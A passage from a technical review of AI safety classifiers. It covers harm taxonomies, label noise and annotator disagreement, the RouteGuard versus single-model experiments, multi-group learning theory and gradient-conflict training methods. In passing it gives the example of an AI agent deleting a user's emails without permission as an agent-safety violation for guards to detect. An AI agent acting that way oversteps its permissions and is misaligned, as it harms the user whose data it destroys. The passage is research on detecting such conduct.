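| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
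| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

The models classified harmful advice even less accurately on the full test. Both the teacher and the smallest networks had an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 0.14, which implies a precision of roughly a third. They missed most of the harmful advice, and most of what they flagged as harmful advice had a different correct label. When the correct label was harmful advice, they usually answered "safe" or "illicit acts".

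Da Cruz Filho and colleagues infer that the taxonomy (the list of categories and their definitions), rather than model size, limits performance. They reason that if a failure persists across a 2,000-fold range of sizes and several architectures, the simplest explanation is the category itself. They had defined harmful advice as the AILuminate category of specialised advice plus any other harm delivered as advice. The added part resembles both ordinary advice and instructions for a crime. They propose dropping it and classifying advice on committing an act under the category for that act.

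### How far the evidence supports that inference

The models were not independent, because every student learned from labels produced by the same teacher, Llama Guard. If Llama Guard failed to flag some kind of harmful advice, each student learned to miss it too. The smaller Llama Guard did not learn from those labels, but Meta built it for much the same list of hazards. In the split by Chen and colleagues, an error copied from the teacher counts as bias, because the models agree on the wrong answer. But a larger student would not fix this error and might reproduce it more closely.

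The teacher's definition was also narrower than the test's. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. The test's category also included other kinds of harmful advice, which Llama Guard was not trained to label that way. On the AILuminate prompts, where the category follows the narrower standard, F1 was between 0.29 and 0.42, well above the 0.20 on the full test. A mismatch in definitions would produce this pattern, but the comparison is rough because F1 also depends on the mix of prompts and only 76 of the AILuminate prompts concerned advice.

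Even 0.42 is poor, perhaps partly because the classifiers saw only prompts. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to evaluate the response and use the prompt as context, but Da Cruz Filho and colleagues labeled each prompt by the hazard it was meant to test. A question about whether to stop taking a medicine could therefore count as harmful advice, although many people ask such questions innocently and a reply with a disclaimer would be acceptable. A classifier that labels this prompt "safe" isn't obviously wrong. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not check their converted labels against human judgment, so nobody knows how many prompts have this problem.

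Model size may also matter a little. The two smallest models in the table score about 0.3 on harmful advice, and the three larger ones score about 0.4. With 76 prompts, this difference could be due to chance, but F1 on illicit acts also rises with each increase in model size, from 0.296 to 0.384.

Another experiment shows how much a classifier can improve when its category definitions change but its size doesn't. Mo and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 8B on GuardZoo, their collection of labelled conversations. Its average F1 per category was 3.9% before they trained it on labels that used GuardZoo's own categories, and 68.8% afterwards. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since the original model had no category for several of the harms, such as unsafe actions by AI agents. Still, the model had enough capacity to learn the new categories from examples.

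The proposal to narrow harmful advice therefore looks sensible, but the distillation results can't establish that the broad category is inherently hard to recognise. Checking this would require relabelling the training prompts under the test's definition and retraining the models. A sharp rise in recall would mean the teacher's labels were the problem. If recall stayed near 0.14 even for large models, the definition or the missing response would be the more likely cause.

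### How often labels are in dispute

GuardZoo's labels give some idea of how hard these definitions are to apply. Mo and colleagues asked three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to decide whether each conversation was safe and, if not, which categories it violated. They accepted a label only when all three models gave exactly the same answer. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human annotators, who worked from written definitions and examples.

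The 38% measures disagreement between models, not between people. It includes cases where all three models labeled a conversation unsafe and differed on a single category. But three models can agree on a wrong label, and people would not have reviewed it because the rule sent them only disputed conversations.

Ovalle and colleagues used a jury of language models to label much of the training data for Iris Content Guard. They compared the jury's labels with those of three human annotators on a sample of the same kind of material. The jury agreed with the human majority on 88% of 2,574 requests and 83% of 4,274 responses. These figures measure agreement on whether the material was safe or harmful, and agreement on the exact category might well be lower.

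Labels can also conflict because two organisations have different policies. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to check the labels in public benchmarks against the Iris policy. Both models marked the original label as wrong under that policy for about 16% of items, most of which were labelled harmful in the benchmarks. Removing those items raised the average F1 of Iris from 0.82 to 0.94 on requests and from 0.82 to 0.93 on responses.

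The effect was largest on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the filter removed 100 of 239 items. The reported scores imply that Iris had flagged about 13 of those 100 and almost all of the other 139. The rest of the 100 are misses under the benchmark's policy but probably correct decisions under the Iris policy. The filter may also have removed some items that were merely difficult, in which case the improvement could overstate the effect of mismatched policies.

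### Why annotator disagreement is not the Bayes limit

A classifier can be right more often than human annotators agree with each other. Suppose the policy gives a clear answer for every text, but each annotator independently makes a careless mistake on 20% of them. Two annotators then agree on only 68% of texts, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A classifier could still be right on every text, since the text contains all the information it needs. The majority vote of three annotators would be right on 89.6%.

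Real measurements show the same thing. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images, and any two of them agreed on 57.6% of the grades on average. An automatic judge matched the majority grade on 67.9% of the images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Russell Richie and colleagues in which models had an F1 score of 67% and humans had 57%.

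A model's agreement with human labels can give a minimum for its accuracy. The model and the human label agree when both are right or when the model repeats a human mistake. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that, where the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. Under that assumption, the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the human labels, so the Iris jury would be right on at least 88% of requests and 83% of responses. The assumption fails if the jury and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, which is quite possible for models trained on human writing.

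The noise floor can also be high when annotators agree perfectly. In the earlier painkiller example, every annotator might reasonably label the question harmless, but that label is wrong for the few people who ask it intending to hurt themselves.

Bad labels cap the score an operator can measure. If 10% of the texts labelled as chemical weapons requests fall outside the category, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 10% of them. A 5% limit on misses will then look impossible to meet, even though the classifier already meets it. Before concluding that a target is out of reach, the operator should have experts recheck the apparent misses.

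### Moving a boundary between categories

Changing a category's definition can shift errors from one category to another even when the classifier stays the same. For example, Ghosh and colleagues list threats under nonviolent crimes, while the Iris policy lists them under violence.

Suppose a test set contains 800 texts about assault, 800 about theft and 200 threats. The violence flag goes up for 760 of the assault texts and 160 of the threats. The flag for nonviolent crime goes up for 760 of the theft texts and 20 of the threats. The two policies give these results:

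| | Threats count as violence | Threats count as nonviolent crime |
|---|---|---|
| FNR for violence | 8% | 5% |
| FNR for nonviolent crime | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong violence flags | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong nonviolent-crime flags | 20 | 0 |

If the limit on misses is 10% in each category, the classifier meets both limits under the first policy and fails one under the second. Switching from the first policy to the second would lower the measured miss rate for violence and raise it for nonviolent crime, as a real trade-off would, even though the classifier still gives every text the same flags. If either flag leads to a block, the service also blocks the same texts as before. Retraining with the new labels could move the threats to the other flag, if the model can recognise them.

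Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that their strongest models often confused violent with nonviolent crime, in both directions. They recommend clearer instructions for annotators rather than a new category. They also propose redefining harmful advice so that advice on committing fraud counts as an illicit act instead. A model that already labels this advice as an illicit act would then be correct, while a model that calls it safe would have the miss counted under illicit acts rather than harmful advice. The score for harmful advice could therefore rise while the score for illicit acts falls, even if nobody retrains the model. An operator can distinguish this effect from a real change in the classifier by rescoring the old model's output under the new definitions before comparing it with the new model's.

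## Whether one model can match a specialist in every category

Even with clear definitions and correct labels, a model's limited capacity may force a trade-off between categories. The proof that separate flags don't conflict assumed unlimited capacity. If a guard model is too small to learn every category well, improving its detection of fraud could worsen its detection of threats.

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Interference is a loss in one category that results from training the same model on others. Measuring it requires a specialist, a model of the same size that learns only one category. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compare shared and specialist translation models with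 a formula that also works for a harm category $k$:

$$I_k = \frac{L_k^{\text{specialist}} - L_k^{\text{shared}}}{L_k^{\text{specialist}}} .$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on test data for category $k$. A negative $I_k$ means interference, and a positive one means synergy, where examples from other categories helped. If the specialist's loss is 0.20 and the shared model's is 0.25, $I_k$ is −0.25.

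### The claim that interference is inevitable

Mo and colleagues, who assembled the GuardZoo conversations, argue that making a single guard model use the same parameters for categories with conflicting decision boundaries "inevitably causes task interference". A decision boundary is the line between texts that break a rule and texts that don't, and it differs between categories. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule on agent safety, but may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content or a cyberattack.

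Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because boundaries can differ without conflicting. For example, a guard that lists every violated category can report the deleted emails under agent safety and not under cyberattacks.

One network can also compute several unrelated functions. Five specialist networks fit side by side inside a network whose layers are five times as wide. Each layer then has 25 blocks of weights. Five hold the specialists' weights and the other 20 are zero, so the specialists never affect one another and the wide network gives exactly the same answers as the five separate ones. This design is wasteful because each specialist processes the language of the text separately, when they could share that step.

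Limited capacity therefore makes interference inevitable only when the network is too small to represent all the category boundaries. A large network could still perform worse than specialists if training fails to find a good solution, but we need experiments to find out whether that happens.

Comparisons of existing guard models can't settle whether one model can match a specialist in every category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models and found that each does better in some domains than in others. Newer models in a series covered more kinds of risk but did not always get better at handling the common ones. Interference between categories could produce this pattern, but so could changes in the training data or the developer's policy.

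### RouteGuard against a single model

Mo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with their own system, RouteGuard. Its router reads a conversation and lists the domains that need inspection, or returns an empty list if the conversation looks safe. Five expert models cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each selected expert identifies the violations in its own domain, and RouteGuard combines the results. The experts are Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 billion parameters. The router is also a Qwen3Guard model and comes in three sizes.

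Mo and colleagues compared the router with a single Qwen3Guard of the same size, trained on the same conversations to cover all 15 categories. The table shows macro category F1, the unweighted average of the 15 categories' F1 scores.

| Router size | Single model of that size | RouteGuard | Difference | RouteGuard's total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.65 | 67.76 | 5.11 | 3.6 billion |
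| 4 billion | 69.93 | 70.24 | 0.31 | 7 billion |
| 8 billion | 70.54 | 70.99 | 0.45 | 11 billion |

RouteGuard outperforms the single model at every router size, but its lead nearly disappears when the single model has 4 billion parameters. Differences of less than half a point could easily come from randomness in training, and Mo and colleagues themselves call the gains over the best single models modest.

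RouteGuard also has more parameters in every row. When the totals are similar, the single model scores higher, with 69.93 at 4 billion parameters against 67.76 for the 3.6-billion RouteGuard, and 70.54 at 8 billion against 70.24 for the 7-billion RouteGuard. RouteGuard may still take less compute to run than a single model with as many parameters, because a harmless text usually needs only the router.

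Other results from the same experiments weaken what looks like the best evidence of interference, the five-point lead at the smallest size. A single Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 67.63 after the same training, almost level with a RouteGuard more than three times its size. A single 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, scored 69.37. So the small Qwen3Guard may simply be a poor starting point for this training.

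Mo and colleagues also replaced the five experts with five generalists, each trained on all 15 categories from a different random start. With a small router choosing two generalists per text, this version slightly beat RouteGuard on macro F1. Each generalist had to learn all the boundaries with only 0.6 billion parameters, so at this size the gain seems to come from combining several models, whether or not they specialise. The experts beat the generalists when the router had 4 billion parameters, but a single model of that size was nearly as good as RouteGuard.

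If sharing parameters inevitably caused interference, it would affect RouteGuard too, because its router is one model that must recognise all five domains. A text that the router classifies as safe never reaches an expert. If the router misses 10% of cyberattacks and the expert misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 19%. When Mo and colleagues kept the experts but tried four simpler kinds of router, macro F1 fell to between 48.55 and 58.96, below even the score of the smallest single model.

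Mo and colleagues calculate macro F1 only on conversations that are truly unsafe, so it doesn't count false alarms on harmless text, and an operator with error targets needs a different measure. When the task was only to separate safe from unsafe, the smallest RouteGuard had an F1 of 88.67, lower than the 89.81 of the single model that was the same size as its router.

### The gap in agent safety

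An average over 15 categories can hide interference in one of them, so the results by domain are more informative. The next table shows how many points of macro F1 a specialist gains over a single model of the same size in the specialist's domain. Negative numbers mean the single model is better.

| Domain | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 13.7 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
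| Cybersecurity | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Physical harm | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Non-violent misconduct | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Social risks | 1.7 | −2.8 | −2.4 |

At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the single model beats the specialist on social risks by more than two points, so learning the other domains may have helped it there. Agent safety is the exception. The smallest agent specialist scores 94.4, while a single model 13 times its size scores 83.1, which supports Mo and colleagues' position.

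Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain that gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model has more than twice as many parameters as five small specialists combined. The shared training may instead have given agent examples too little weight. The difference in task could also contribute, since the agent specialist answers one yes/no question, while the single model has to list every violation across 15 categories.

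Another experiment suggests that even a small guard model can be trained to classify agent behavior with little loss of performance on ordinary text. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases, rewritten as conversations and as logs of one or more agents at work. The model's F1 on ATBench, a test with agent logs, rose from 9.8 to 66.4, while its average score on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points.

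The training method mattered a lot. Pham and colleagues added a loss term that makes the network's internal representations of the same case more similar across different formats. Without it, the same network trained on the same data scored only 42.6 on ATBench.

Specialists still outscored UniGuard on tests of their own tasks. AgentDoG, a guard for agent logs with 4 billion parameters, scored 71.1 on ATBench. PolicyGuard, which looks for violations of written policies, scored 87.6 on its own benchmark, compared with 64.8 for UniGuard, but only 7.1 on ATBench. UniGuard's training data contained no policy tasks, so its lower score on PolicyGuard's benchmark isn't a sign of interference. UniGuard also only separates safe from unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether performance on one harm category fell as another improved.

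### Unfamiliar sources and new domains

Mo and colleagues kept two of GuardZoo's nine source datasets out of training to test the systems on unfamiliar text. All of them scored much lower, but RouteGuard's lead grew. With a 4-billion-parameter router, its macro F1 was 31.0, against 20.6 for the single Qwen3Guard model of the same size.

The choice of base model again explains much of the difference. A single Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 28.9, which cuts RouteGuard's lead to about two points. Specialisation may help with unfamiliar text, but a fair test would compare experts and single models built from several base models.

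In another test, Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one at a time. They trained the single models further on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert, left the old ones unchanged, and updated the router with a 20% sample from all the domains. The single models got worse at naming categories, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

Networks often lose old skills when they train only on new material. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, is a different problem from limited capacity. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.93 when it trained on all the domains together, so it had enough capacity for them. The test also favoured RouteGuard, because its router trained again on the older domains and the single models apparently did not. Training them on the same 20% sample might have prevented much of the loss.

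RouteGuard's design helps operators who often add categories, because an unchanged fraud expert will classify a given text exactly as before. However, an updated router may no longer send that text to the fraud expert.

### What multi-group learning guarantees

The theory of multi-group learning asks whether one predictor can do about as well as a specialist on every group of inputs. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, start with a restricted class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors and a collection of groups that may overlap. They look for a predictor $f$ that satisfies

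$$L(f \mid g) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h \mid g) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $L(h \mid g)$ is the loss of $h$ on the items in group $g$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only straight-line boundaries, and two groups each have a line that separates harmful from harmless items almost perfectly. If the lines are different, no single line suits both groups. When the groups don't overlap, it is easy to use each group's own line for its items. Items in both groups are harder to handle because each can get only one prediction.

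*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) solves this with a list of rules of the form "if the item is in group $g$, use predictor $h$". The first rule that applies makes the prediction. The algorithm starts with the predictor that has the lowest loss over all items. It then searches for a group on which some member of $\mathcal{H}$ beats the current list by more than the tolerance, and puts a rule for that group at the top.

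A new rule for one group can worsen the predictions for an earlier group where the two groups overlap, and the algorithm may then have to add another rule for the earlier group. The process must end, because every new rule lowers the overall loss. Suppose the first predictor is wrong on 20% of items, every group contains at least 10% of items, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Each rule lowers the overall error by at least half a percentage point, so the algorithm stops after at most 40 rules.

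A rule at the top of the list overrides any older rule for the same group, so the algorithm can delete the older one. The finished list therefore needs at most one predictor per group plus a default. This list usually lies outside $\mathcal{H}$. For example, if $\mathcal{H}$ contains only linear predictors, a list that combines several of them is usually not linear. The theorem therefore guarantees that a larger system built from networks of fixed size can match every specialist, but not that a single network of that size can.

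The guarantee also depends on how the operator measures loss. It holds for calibration and for losses that average a penalty over items, such as the share of wrong predictions. It can fail for a weighted sum of FNR and FPR, as Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris had already shown.

Suppose a classifier is scored by the sum of its false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR), where lower is better. In a group with base rate $\pi$, flagging a text that is harmful with probability $p$ reduces the FNR in proportion to $p/\pi$ and raises the FPR in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-\pi)$, so flagging lowers the sum only if $p$ is greater than $\pi$. Suppose 10% of Spanish messages are harmful, 50% of medical messages are, and 30% of messages that are both Spanish and medical are. Flagging the messages that are both lowers the sum for the Spanish group but raises it for the medical group.

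The conflict disappears if the operator sets a fixed penalty for each miss and each false alarm, because the best decision about a text then depends only on the probability that the text is harmful. Rothblum and Yona prove that the guarantee can be achieved exactly when this kind of independence holds, provided the loss has a unique best prediction for any single item.

A more basic obstacle is that the predictor must be given each item's groups, both in training and in use, as *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) states. When the groups are harm categories, a rule that begins "if the text is a request for biological weapons" requires the answer the classifier is supposed to find. RouteGuard's router has to guess the domain, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the router's mistakes.

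The theory is more useful for groups that can be identified from the input, such as languages or agent logs. An operator could use it to build a fraud flag that makes about as few mistakes on Polish texts as the best fraud classifier for Polish. Separate flags for the harm categories avoid the problem because each one runs on every text, but they still need enough capacity.

### Shared models in translation

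Multilingual translation tests capacity better than the guard experiments do, because Shaham and colleagues trained both shared models and specialists at four sizes. The models translated from English into 15 languages, with training sets ranging from 156,000 sentence pairs for Gujarati to 52 million for Czech. The table shows the number of languages in which the shared model beat a specialist of the same size on BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations.

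| Parameters in each model | Languages in which the shared model won |
|---|---|
| 11 million | 2 of 15 |
| 44 million | 6 of 15 |
| 176 million | 8 of 15 |
| 704 million | 15 of 15 |

The smallest shared model scored 16.7 for Czech, compared with 19.6 for the Czech specialist. The largest shared model scored 23.4, compared with 22.9 for the specialist. It also beat the best specialist of any size in every language, although fifteen specialists of its size would have 15 times as many parameters in total.

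To find the causes of interference, Shaham and colleagues varied one factor at a time. With plenty of Spanish data, changing the other language from French to Chinese made little difference, and neither did drawing the same amount of other data from 14 languages instead of one. Model size, the amount of Spanish data and its share of the training mix mattered much more. When Spanish made up a fifth of 75 million sentence pairs, the two smallest models had severe interference, the 176-million-parameter model had none, and the largest benefited from the other languages.

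Developers can change a language's share of the training mix through a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. A language with a share $s$ of the data appears in training in proportion to $s^{1/T}$. At $T=1$, training includes about 330 Czech sentences for every Gujarati one, and at $T=5$ only about three.

In the smallest model, raising $T$ from 1 to 5 improved Gujarati from 2.5 to 9.2 but lowered Czech from 16.7 to 14.5, which looks like a typical trade-off between categories. But in the largest model, the common choice of $T=5$ was worse than $T=2$ for 12 of the 15 languages, including several with little data. Shaham and colleagues suspect that poor settings like this explain some earlier reports of severe interference.

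Results from translation models may be too optimistic for harm categories, because a translation model's input includes a marker for the language to produce, while a guard's input has no marker for the harm category. Multi-group learning also assumes that the group can be identified from the input.

### How much extra capacity more tasks need

Later research on language models has measured how quickly the need for capacity grows. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss for each language with the formula

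$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data per language. The fitted value of $\phi$ is 0.11, which means that adding languages uses up some capacity, but not much. The value of $\psi$ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own when others are present.

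Under this formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without losing performance needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total. If harm categories followed the same pattern, which nobody has tested, covering 15 categories instead of one would take a model about twice as large, while 15 separate specialists would take 15 times the parameters.

Very small models fare worse. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a network with 1.49 million parameters to correct informal spellings such as "tmrw" in up to 12 languages. The score measures how much of the needed correction the network achieves, where 1 is perfect. The average score over the ten languages the network could handle at all peaked at 0.316 with two training languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve. The English score fell from 0.384 when the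 network was trained on English alone to 0.088.

Adding languages also added data in that experiment, so a shortage of total data doesn't explain the decline. When Rahbar held the total fixed, the decline was 52% instead of 40%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of limited capacity and less training on each language, and it covers only one model size. Still, da Cruz Filho and colleagues' smallest guard models had about 4 million parameters, so a similar decline is a real possibility for guards that must run on cheap hardware.

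More capacity can reverse such losses. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered their results on all five benchmarks, but a larger multilingual model beat the smaller ones on all five, including one trained only on English. A larger English-only model might have done better still, so this comparison has the same weakness as RouteGuard's.

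At least one study still finds a penalty. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared multilingual models with monolingual ones from the same families on judging the meanings of ambiguous words in English and Spanish. The multilingual models did consistently worse. They also attended less to the words that settle the meaning and split more words into pieces, and such differences statistically accounted for the gap. This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that a larger model would have the same problem.

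Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is no Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, prove that a model can cover many languages without running out of capacity in at least one part, the vectors that represent words. For words to keep the same pattern of similarities in every language, and for translations to lie closer together than words with different meanings, the number of dimensions has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Their construction joins a shared vector for the meaning to a short one for the language, and 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. Harm categories are less alike than translations of the same word, so a safety classifier may need more dimensions than this. The proof also shows only that a good arrangement of vectors exists, and training may fail to find it.

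## Conflicting gradients during training

A network with enough capacity for every harm category can still perform badly on some of them, because training may not find weights that work for all of them. Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network on several tasks, often attribute this to conflicting gradients. In a safety classifier, each harm category $k$ is a task with its own loss $L_k$.

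### What a conflict is

The gradient $g_k$ of category $k$'s loss is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. Two categories' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, meaning that a small step against one gradient lowers that category's loss and raises the other's. In a classifier with a separate output for each category, gradients can conflict only in the shared layers, because weights used only for the weapons output do not affect the fraud loss.

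Gradients can conflict even when there is no trade-off between categories. Suppose a network has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, with a fraud loss of $x^2$ and a threat loss of $(x+y)^2$. At $(1,-2)$, both losses equal 1. The gradients there are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,-2)$, and their dot product is $-4$, so they conflict. A step against the fraud gradient alone, to $(0.8,-2)$, lowers the fraud loss to 0.64 but raises the threat loss to 1.44. Moving in a straight line from $(1,-2)$ to the origin instead steadily lowers both losses to zero.

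Now suppose there is only one parameter, and the losses are $x^2$ and $(x-1)^2$. Between 0 and 1, every move that lowers one loss raises the other, so this is a true trade-off. At $x=0.25$ the gradients are 0.5 and $-1.5$, and three-quarters of the first plus one-quarter of the second is exactly zero. A point is Pareto stationary if some set of weights makes the gradients cancel in this way:

$$\sum_k w_k\, g_k = 0, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

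For this to hold with two non-zero gradients, they must point in exactly opposite directions. But two gradients conflict whenever the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, as in the first example, where it is 135 degrees.

Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but Sener and Koltun (2018) note in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* that the reverse may not hold. In the first example, $(0,-2)$ is Pareto stationary but not on the front. The fraud loss is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero, and putting all the weight on fraud satisfies the stationarity condition. The threat loss is still 4, and raising $y$ to zero would eliminate it without increasing the fraud loss.

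### PCGrad

The best-known remedy removes the conflicting part of each gradient before taking a step. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call it PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. For each pair of tasks, the algorithm calculates the dot product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, both stay as they are. If it is negative, PCGrad replaces the first gradient with

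$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 ,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_2$, and changes the second in the same way, using the original $g_1$. The training step then uses the sum of the changed gradients.

The gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.6,0.8)$ both have length 1, and they conflict because their dot product is $-0.6$. Removing each gradient's component along the other changes $g_1$ to $(1,0)+0.6\,(-0.6,0.8)=(0.64,0.48)$ and $g_2$ to $(-0.6,0.8)+0.6\,(1,0)=(0,0.8)$. The adjusted gradients sum to $(0.64,1.28)$.

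Without PCGrad, the sum would have been $(0.4,0.8)$, which points in the same direction and is shorter by a factor of 1.6. More generally, for any two conflicting gradients of equal length at an angle $\phi$, the projected sum is $(1-\cos\phi)(g_1+g_2)$, so PCGrad has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

PCGrad changes the direction of the summed gradient only if the two gradients differ in length. Suppose the first gradient is $(10,0)$ and the second is $(-0.6,0.8)$, which is a tenth as long. Their ordinary sum is $(9.4,0.8)$, and a small step against it raises the second loss. PCGrad gives $(6.4,5.6)$, and a small step against that lowers both losses.

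This agrees with the theory that Yu and colleagues offer. They state that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, and blame a combination of conflict, a large difference in length and high curvature. When the loss surface curves sharply, a step improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and damages the other task more. One of their theorems gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than an ordinary step. Among them is

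$$\cos\phi \;\le\; -\,\frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2+\|g_2\|^2} .$$

If the two gradients have equal lengths, the right-hand side is $-1$, so the guarantee covers only exactly opposite gradients. If their lengths are 10 and 1, the right-hand side is about $-0.2$. The example's cosine of $-0.6$ is below that, so the guarantee applies if the curvature and the step size are also large enough.

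With three or more tasks, PCGrad can leave some conflicts in place. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* that it handles the other tasks one at a time in random order, and that a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Which task suffers then depends on the order. Their alternative makes a conflicting gradient perpendicular to all the other gradients at once, so the combined step conflicts with none of them.

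### MGDA and CAGrad

Sener and Koltun adapted an older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. MGDA looks for the weights that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If the shortest sum is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a small enough step against that sum lowers every loss. For two tasks, the weight on the first gradient is

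$$w = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2} ,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With gradients of $(10,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, the long one gets a weight of only 0.06.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which stays closer to ordinary training. CAGrad considers all steps within a distance $c\,\|g_0\|$ of the average gradient $g_0$ and chooses the one that makes the smallest gain on any task as large as possible. Setting $c$ to zero gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA.

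The table shows how fast each method lowers each loss per unit of distance moved, for a very small step, using the gradients of unequal length. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Method | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 9.96 | −0.53 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | 8.21 | −0.04 |
| PCGrad | 7.53 | 0.08 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.8$ | 5.80 | 0.30 |
| MGDA | 0.75 | 0.75 |

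Here MGDA treats the two tasks equally, but gives up more than nine-tenths of the first task's progress. Whether that is sensible depends on why the first gradient is longer. Multiplying the fraud loss by ten makes its gradient ten times as long without changing anything about fraud. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this sensitivity to scale as a limitation of the approach, and warns that a Pareto optimal solution can still be unacceptable on a critical task.

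If $c$ is below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary training does. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so their results depend on the starting weights. None of these methods accounts for an operator's error limits. One of them might stop at a point where the classifier misses half of all weapons requests, if every small change that reduced those misses would worsen performance on another category.

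### Tuned weights as a rival

The simplest alternative is scalarization, which trains on a weighted sum of the losses, $\sum_k w_k L_k$, with fixed weights. If all the weights are positive, the minimum of this sum is on the Pareto front. If the losses are also convex (bowl-shaped), each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, so no other method can do better than well-chosen weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, so PCGrad and related methods may still help.

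Methods for handling conflicting gradients have produced some large gains, and Yu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on a set of reinforcement learning problems. But Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, suspected that many published comparisons had used badly tuned baselines. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, on 41 million and 26 million sentence pairs, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% to trace a curve of possible results. They then trained networks of the same size for the same number of steps with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialised methods, tuning the learning rate for each.

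The results of every specialised method fell on the same trade-off curve as those from fixed weights. The methods adjust the task weights during training, but in most runs the weights they chose barely changed. The same happened with French and German. With French and Romanian, which had only 610,000 examples, a sampling mix of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages. The specialised methods kept the weights nearly equal and did worse.

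Xin and colleagues also show that a coarse learning-rate search can easily produce a false gain. When they searched a grid of three values, the choice of grid changed the results six to seven times as much as a new random seed did. Calculating a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A deeper network trained with fixed task weights ran at about the same speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

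### What fixed weights can miss

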